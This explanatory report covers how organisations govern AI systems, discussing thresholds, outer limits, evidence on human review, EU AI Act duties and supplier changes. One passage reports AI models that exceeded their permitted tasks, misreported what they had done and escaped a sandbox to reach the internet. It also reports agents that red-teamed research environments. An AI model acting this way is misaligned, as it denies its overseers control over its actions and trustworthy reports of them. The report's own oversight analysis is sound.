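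Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either group, a difference at least this large would still occur in about one pilot in six.

Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each one alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the two. An owner should insist on parallel screening in a trial like this, because without it the owner can't tell whether the model has become worse or the applicants have changed.

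The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

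Amsterdam's experience doesn't refute Rudin, since a forest would have learned from the same archive. But readability helped less than it had with pneumonia, because doctors knew that asthma was dangerous, whereas nobody at city hall could tell by looking that the curve for the number of addresses was wrong. The city discovered the bias by counting wrongful flags, which it could also have done with a black box.

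### Whether to release

An owner can refuse to release a model even if it cannot interpret the model or reliably correct it. The owner needs the authority to refuse, test results it is willing to act on, and something else to use in the meantime.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent at difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. As the developer, OpenAI had far more access to the model than the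 benefits office could expect, but it still chose to withhold the model rather than release it with these faults.

A model that goes beyond its task is more dangerous if it has strong hacking skills. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra had given conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used for customers, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A perfect score on one test of staying within limits therefore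 did not mean that GPT-6 Astra would do well on another, and OpenAI could not assume that the next version would match that score.

Withholding a model from customers does not prevent harm during training. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

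The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before restarting training. OpenAI also barred its models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of 22 October.

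On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to go public. Customers can infer from the release that OpenAI considered this version good enough, but they could tell whether the company had corrected the faults only from results on the same tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

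An owner can more easily reject a new system while the existing way of doing the work is still available. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it held back the next version, and Amsterdam still had its caseworkers. The benefits office would find it much harder to reject a random forest if it had already reassigned the officials who used to pick files by hand.

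## Decisions in operation

After the benefits office releases the random forest, it still has to decide what to do with the scores. Although the forest is a black box, the office can write these decisions as rules that anyone can read, such as "An application that scores above 0.60 goes to an investigator" and "No payment stops until an investigator has decided."

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the office counts an application as wrong only if the applicant stands to receive at least 500 euros too much, and 300 of the 10,000 applications a year are wrong. The office compares two thresholds:

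| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong applications caught | 60% of 300 = 180 | 40% of 300 = 120 |
| Correct applications flagged | 5% of 9,700 = 485 | 2% of 9,700 = 194 |
| People sent to investigators | 665 | 314 |
| Share rightly sent | 180/665 = 27% | 120/314 = 38% |

The lower threshold finds 60 more wrong applications, but it also sends 291 more people with correct applications to an investigator, almost five needless investigations for each extra wrong application found. The head of claims can judge whether this is worth it, and an applicants' association can dispute that judgement, without either knowing anything about the 500 trees.

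The percentages come from tests, including a random sample of files with low scores. The results also depend on how common wrong applications are. If their number fell to 150 while the forest and the lower threshold stayed the same, the system would flag 90 of them and about 493 correct applications, so only 15% of the referrals would be justified.

A threshold also determines which applications nobody investigates. Under the lower threshold, 9,335 applications pass without an investigation, including 120 wrong ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends on both the reviewers' competence and which outputs reach them.

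One remedy is to keep checking some files that the model did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food benefits. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review. With perfect detection the numbers were 21 and 27. But the simulation assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, far more than the 27% or 38% in the benefits office.

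### Outer limits

An outer limit is a written rule placed around a model that blocks or permits its outputs or actions, whatever the model computes. Suppose the office also used a robot that carried files between buildings and a language model that could look up records, write letters and make small payments.

| Outer limit | Example | What it guarantees | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
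| Permission list | The model may query only the tax register and the benefits files | No other data through this connection | Misuse of the tax register |
| Spending cap | The model may pay an applicant at most 200 euros without an official | No larger payment to anyone | 10,000 wrong payments of 200 euros, or 2 million euros |
| Blocked output | The mail system holds back any letter containing "refused" | No letter with that word leaves unchecked | "We are unable to continue with your application" |
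| Speed rule | The motor cannot drive the robot faster than 6 km/h | No faster driving under its own power | A collision at 5 km/h |

The check guarantees that no action meeting the blocked condition takes effect, provided that every action passes through the check, the check receives correct facts, and its code is correct. These conditions do not depend on the model, so the office can retrain or replace it without losing the guarantee. An instruction in the system prompt is not an outer limit, because the model may not follow it.

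Engineers have long relied on such limits. Manheim and Homewood mention medical pumps with fixed dose ranges, autopilots that pilots may use only at certain altitudes and speeds, and industrial robots in safety cages. People also monitor all three continuously, and failures still happen. Manheim and Homewood think a programmed limit is enough without human oversight only if its designers have formalised every relevant system and scenario, which is realistic for a fuel pump but is unlikely to be for a model that writes letters.

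### A distance rule for cars

Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of formal rules for self-driving cars. One of them gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear car has a reaction time t, during which it may accelerate by at most a. It then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. (If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.)

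Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with t = 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A rear car that keeps this distance, and brakes as soon as the gap becomes shorter, will not run into the front car, whatever the learned part of its software outputs.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, it slows much faster than the assumed 8 m/s², and the rear car would have needed a gap of 65 metres. The rule also needs a measured distance, which the car may get from a learned network that reads camera images. If the network misses the front car, there is no distance to put into the formula. The rule covers only collisions that the car would cause, so another driver can still hit it from behind.

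### Harms that do not fit a condition

Some harms can't be blocked because nobody can state them in terms that software can check. The office may want to avoid sending letters that mislead applicants, but a letter can mislead by leaving something out. The office could have a second language model read each letter and block the misleading ones. That might help, but the second model is also a black box, so the office would be relying on its measured error rate instead of a guarantee.

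Unfair treatment of a group is also hard to block, because it appears only when someone compares many referrals. Mrs Holt's referral breaks no rule, since the office may investigate anyone. The office could write a rule that suspends the forest if its referral rate for parents who took leave is more than one and a half times the rate for other applicants. It would first have to choose the groups and the ratio, and by the time the rule suspended the forest, the parents whose referrals revealed the difference would already have come under investigation.

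Limits can also cause harm in combination. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) warn that risks can arise even when every component behaves as intended. They apply a method from safety engineering that treats safety as keeping a whole system within its bounds. Suppose the office caps referrals at 25 a day and holds the payment on each flagged file until an investigator has seen it. If the forest flags 60 files on the day after a holiday, 35 families wait longer for their money, although the forest, the cap and the hold all work as designed. The method would reveal this problem because it starts from the losses the owner wants to prevent, such as a family losing its home, and then models who and what controls the payment.

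An AI agent needs limits on every route it could use. In 2026 some agents reached systems outside their permitted scope.

### How often reviewers override

When no rule can block a harm, owners usually rely on a person to review each decision. How often reviewers depart from the AI's advice varies greatly.

In Douglas County, Colorado, child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool gives some teams a risk score from 1 to 20. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings on 207 reports and found only two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with the tool, they said it relied too heavily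 on a family's history and lacked context.

In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI, but followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time. Even participants who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by almost 50 percentage points in some conditions.

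The number of overrides is a poor measure of how well people review decisions. Suppose investigators clear 194 of the 314 people referred under the higher threshold. That is the right number, but if they picked the 194 at random, they would clear about 74 of the 120 wrong applications. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that 90% of the American judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations did worse than the algorithm, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations.

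### Whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers can test this by giving reviewers wrong advice on purpose. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with an AI's suggestions. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

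AI advice can improve decisions overall and still mislead people in some cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own errors but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

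The sources seem to have influenced whether doctors kept their right answers. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the AI's answer, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may just have been more plausible. An owner should still be careful about adding citations or reasons to a model's output in the hope that reviewers will notice more errors.

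Warning people that an AI may discriminate may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues divided 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany into three groups that chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow its advice as the group with the fair AI. The group without AI favoured women, while the group with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

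Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the staff chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the AI's advice. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from this experiment that organisations should stop relying on individual reviewers and build a system that addresses both human and AI biases.

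### Review that works, and Green's criticism

The best evidence for human review comes from real decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another Colorado county, where teams of social workers could see a risk score for some families but not for others. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse, and that forcing the teams to investigate every family above a certain score would not have helped. They had to estimate this because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone.

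Unlike the participants in most experiments, the social workers had information that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used a family's past records but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. The teams also knew what information went into the score, though nobody explained why a particular score was high. This suggests that the office should give its investigators information the forest doesn't have, such as Mrs Holt's letter about her parental leave, instead of asking them to judge the same 15 fields again.

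People can also use a score in ways its designers did not intend. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, 86 employment caseworkers received predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed, so that they could help those at risk of long unemployment. Arni and Körtner (2026) found in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* that the caseworkers instead put more effort into people with short predicted durations. They think the caseworkers feared blame if someone with a good forecast stayed unemployed, because a supervisor could no longer attribute the result to a difficult case.

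*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that rely on human review. Some forbid decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by having an official click "confirm". Others give officials discretion or demand "meaningful" oversight, which requires a reviewer to be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green argues that people mostly override algorithms badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and that they keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

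Green's second criticism is that such policies make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame from the managers who chose it to the officials who review its output. He says that if officials often have to override an algorithm because nobody trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it wants the algorithm, show evidence that the planned form of review works, and obtain public approval before using it.

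Green's demand for evidence has held up better than his general pessimism. The trial by Grimon and Mills provides the kind of evidence he asks for, and its results favoured the reviewers. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks. An owner therefore can't assume that a result from one setting applies to another.

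The benefits office can test its investigators by adding to their work 50 files that it knows were wrongly flagged. If the investigators clear 30 of them, the office can estimate that they recognise between about 46% and 72% of mistaken referrals.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with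 some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Under the Act, systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits are high-risk, so the forest would probably fall under Article 14. The three written rules would not, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 14 would therefore not protect Mrs Holt from the rule that treats her parental leave as a gap.

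The article does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 requires only that people be able to catch errors, not that they catch them. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act asserts without evidence that oversight is effective. An office could meet the wording of the article by appointing a trained reviewer with a stop button, yet still miss half of the mistaken referrals. The reviewer may also lack the authority to use the button. One of the mistaken assumptions about oversight listed in TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, is that operators have the authority to decide.

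### Monitoring and logs

To check whether the forest still works, the office needs to log each score, the version of the forest, the threshold in force, the investigator's decision and reasons, and what turned out to be true. Under the AI Act, user organisations will have to keep for at least six months the logs that a high-risk system generates.

Someone also has to decide beforehand which results would be bad enough to act on. Suppose the office uses the lower threshold, under which 27% of referrals should be correct, and checks each batch of 200 referrals. It expects about 54 correct referrals per batch and sets the alarm at 40 or fewer. If nothing has changed, chance alone will set off the alarm in fewer than 2% of batches. If the true share of correct referrals has fallen to 15%, the alarm will go off about 98% of the time.

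At 665 referrals a year, a batch of 200 takes between three and four months to accumulate. Under the higher threshold, with 314 referrals a year, it takes more than seven months, which is longer than the minimum period for keeping logs. With a threshold that spares more people, the office therefore takes longer to notice that the forest has become worse. It could partly offset this delay by investigating more files at random.

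Logs help only if someone can recognise an error in them. According to Manheim and Homewood, a second review may find errors that a tired or careless reviewer missed, but more reviews won't help if the reviewers don't understand the kind of failure involved. They add that feedback can mask errors, as when police find crime wherever a model sends them to patrol.

### Stopping the system

The office should agree on what will stop the forest, and on who may order it, while nobody is under pressure:

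| What happens | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The tax register sends no data | Stop scoring at once | The software, automatically |
| 40 or fewer of 200 referrals prove right | Pause until someone has found the cause | The head of claims or a deputy |
| A family loses its benefit through a mistaken referral | Pause the same day | Any investigator |
| A court finds the selection unlawful, or the office no longer needs it | Withdraw the forest | The office's director |

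It makes sense to let more people pause a system than restart it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a week of faulty operation. The office can estimate the effect of a pause. If it picked 665 files a year at random instead of using the forest, it would find about 20 wrong applications rather than 180, so a month's pause would leave about 13 more undetected. That loss is small enough to justify a pause for most suspected faults.

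Random selection is a useful fallback because it needs no model or special skill. The office could also return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or to selection by officials, as Amsterdam did. But Green notes that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their work, so officials who have not picked files by hand for three years may do it badly. The office could have them select some files by hand every month to stay in practice.

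If nobody inside an organisation stops a system, outsiders may take years to do so. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) studies six American systems. One of them made automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, and the courts and the legislature reversed this approach between 2017 and 2024. In New York, the state's AI for detecting unemployment fraud began as a crisis measure and became permanent without outside intervention. Srivastava proposes approvals with an expiry date, which would prevent temporary systems from becoming permanent in this way.

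## Decisions held by a supplier

An owner that buys or rents a system shares decisions about it with the supplier, which may change the system after the owner has approved it. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American non-profit, had a chatbot called Tessa that began giving weight-loss tips to people at risk of an eating disorder after its supplier changed it.

### Tessa

Psychologists from several American universities built the chatbot Tessa, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), to lead young women through an eating disorder prevention course in eight conversations. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team wrote the replies in advance and entered them into software from X2AI, a private company later called Cass.

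Some of the chatbot Tessa's prewritten replies were inappropriate at first. When it asked users what they liked about themselves, one answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team read about 52,000 user comments over six months, which took up to 60 hours, and rewrote replies like this one. The team could edit the text without X2AI's help, but the company controlled other parts of the system, including a ready-made module for users in crisis and an AI component that classified the tone of each message.

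The researchers also tested the course in a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell slightly more in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal. After six months, the odds of not having an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group. For example, if 90% of the women on the waiting list had no eating disorder, about 95% of those in the chatbot group would have had none.

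These results apply to the version with prewritten replies. NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, according to Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal. Later that year Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers.

Cass and NEDA disagree about whether Cass was allowed to make this change. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says the feature was part of a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody had asked what an upgrade might include.

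They also disagree about earlier complaints. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa advised a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws says this reply was prewritten and did not involve generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, says her team did not write it. The reply could have come from material that Cass added, but nobody has established this. Rauws also says NEDA reported a generated answer to Cass in early 2023, but Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If he is right, someone at NEDA had seen an answer from the new feature months before the chatbot went offline.

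In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa for support. Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that a psychologist got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

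NEDA could therefore still withdraw the system, even though it could not inspect the new feature and says it never approved it. But it had little to put in Tessa's place, because it was about to close its telephone helpline. (Thompson later said that the helpline and the chatbot had been separate decisions.)

### Four supply arrangements

How much a customer can decide depends on what it buys and where the system runs:

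| Arrangement | What the customer can decide | What the supplier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bought rule engine | The rules, if the licence lets the customer edit them, and when to install updates, if the engine runs on its own computers | The software that runs the rules, its built-in modules and any updates to a hosted version |
| Model reached through an interface | The version it requests, the system prompt, the data it sends and what happens to the output | The weights, training, filters and hardware, and how long each version stays available |
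| Model the customer fine-tunes on the supplier's computers | All of the above, plus the extra training examples and which tuned version to use | The original model, the training methods on offer and the retirement date |
| Open-weight model the customer hosts | The version, further training, direct edits, the hardware and the withdrawal date | The original data and training, the licence and whether to publish a successor |

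A model fine-tuned through a supplier may not last as long as the customer expects. The tuned model usually stays on the supplier's computers and depends on the original model. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its older GPT-3 models in January 2024, so customers who had fine-tuned them had to repeat the work on a newer model.

If the benefits office hosts an open-weight model, the supplier can't alter or remove its copy. Test results from January still apply in December if the applications are similar and the office hasn't changed its set-up. But the office has to maintain the system itself. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The office also needs staff who can run them. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the need for special hardware leads many organisations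 to use a cloud provider, which makes them dependent on a supplier again.

### When a hosted model changes

A customer that uses a model through an interface can often choose a fixed version, a practice engineers call version pinning. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o under that general name and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A program that requests a dated name gets the same version until OpenAI retires it, but OpenAI can switch the general name to a different version.

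Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed in 2023 how much two versions of a model with the same name can differ. They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. In the final version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

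These figures don't prove that GPT-4 had become less capable. The later version often put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running until the marks were removed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the study's first draft tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. This criticism matters less to a customer than to a researcher, because if the benefits office has software that reads the model's output, a new formatting mark can break it even though the model is as capable as before.

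Pinning a model version doesn't rule out every change, because the supplier also runs the computers. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Customers had complained for weeks, but Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problem.

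The office can check for changes by sending the model the same 200 invented applications every night. If a change affects 2% of answers, the probability that at least one of the 200 answers will differ is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Language models can give different answers to the same question even when the model has not changed, so the office should first record how much the answers vary from night to night.

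Mäntymäki and colleagues list version control of the AI system and version control of the algorithm inside it as separate tasks. An office that rents a model can control versions of the system by keeping every version of its prompts, thresholds and rules, but for the algorithm it can record only the version name that the supplier reports.

Suppliers also retire pinned versions. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Suppose the office wants to test the replacement on 3,000 applications, and an official needs half an hour to establish the right answer for each. That would take 1,500 hours, or more than four officials working full-time for 60 days. If the office has kept the applications and right answers from its last test, it can run the new version on them in a day and have officials read only the answers that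 differ from the saved ones. It should add some recent applications, since the old ones may no longer resemble those it receives.

ChatGPT users have had even less warning. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests. An organisation whose staff use a consumer product like this for work can't count on having time to test a replacement model.

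### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City could have avoided most of its trouble with MyCity, its chatbot for business owners, because the city decided when to release it. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot gave wrong advice about tips, and also wrongly said that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

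The city could have found such errors without seeing inside Microsoft's model, since it had the regulations and lawyers who knew them. If the chatbot got one in ten legal questions wrong, a lawyer who checked 30 answers would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Instead, the website asked visitors to report inaccuracies through a feedback form, according to The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024).

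After the first reports in March 2024, the city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

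The problems continued into 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that when auditors asked the chatbot the same question about business waste twice, it first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The technology office said it had tested the chatbot, but its evidence for a 2023 test was a one-page summary, too brief for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

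The two sides also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. The technology office claimed more than 95%, but the auditors objected that it had left some questions out of the calculation, and they put the figure for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also reported that 71% of users who rated an answer were dissatisfied, while the office said only about 2.25% of all responses drew negative feedback. Both percentages are based on much the same complaints, since users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 50 of the 70 who rated an answer rated it negatively. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because a shopkeeper may well believe a wrong answer about the law.

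In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February, almost two years after the first reports that it gave illegal advice.

### Provider and deployer in EU law

The EU's AI Act divides duties according to what each organisation does. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The benefits office would be both if it trained its own random forest, but only a deployer if it bought a finished system.

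For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties before release. It must manage the risks, check the training data, write the technical documentation and instructions, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using the system if it may present a risk. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The July 2026 amendment relaxed the Act's general rule on AI training for staff but, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), left these more specific requirements in place.

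Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. **It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.** A contract can still divide the duties differently between the two companies.
2. **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** This means a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether the system complies with the Act or alters its intended purpose.
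3. **It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.** The office would do this if it bought a general writing assistant and began using it to recommend which benefit applications to refuse.

The original provider then normally has to cooperate with the new one, including by sharing information and giving technical access. But the original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that overlooked such a clause in the terms of use could have all the duties of a provider without the right to the help it needs to fulfil them.

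Most of these rules do not apply yet. Articles 25 and 26, like Article 14, have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply even without such a change, and the original 2024 text gave them until 2 August 2030.

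Since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to mark generated content in a machine-detectable form. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these duties also fall on an organisation that has developed its own branded chatbot, even if another company supplies the model. Most such organisations are legally responsible for marking the content but will have to ask the model's supplier for a way to do it.

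### Modifying a general-purpose model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

A customer that fine-tunes such a model could become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. The customer's duties then cover only the modification.

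A common estimate of the number of operations in training is:

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the office fine-tunes the model on 1,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each and runs through them five times, it processes 5 million tokens. That takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the limit.

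If a customer can't find out how much computation it took to train the original model, the Commission uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² for others.

This criterion is easy to apply, but it measures how much computation a modification takes, not how much it changes the model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give hostile answers on unrelated subjects by tuning it on only 6,000 examples, which would almost certainly take far less computation than the limit. The criterion also applies only to duties for the model, so if the office uses its tuned model to recommend refusals, it can still be the provider of a high-risk system, however little computation the tuning took.

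### What a contract can secure

A contract can give the owner a say in some of the decisions that the supplier would otherwise make alone. For a hosted language model, the benefits office might ask for these terms:

- **Changes**: the supplier runs a named version and does not alter it, its filters or its functions without the office's written consent.
- **Retirement**: the supplier gives six months' notice and keeps the old and new versions available side by side.
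- **Testing**: the office may run its own tests, including attempts to provoke failures, and sees the supplier's test results for similar uses.
- **Faults**: the supplier reports any fault that may have affected answers within one working day.
- **Leaving**: the office can take its prompts, training examples and logs with it in a form that other software can read.

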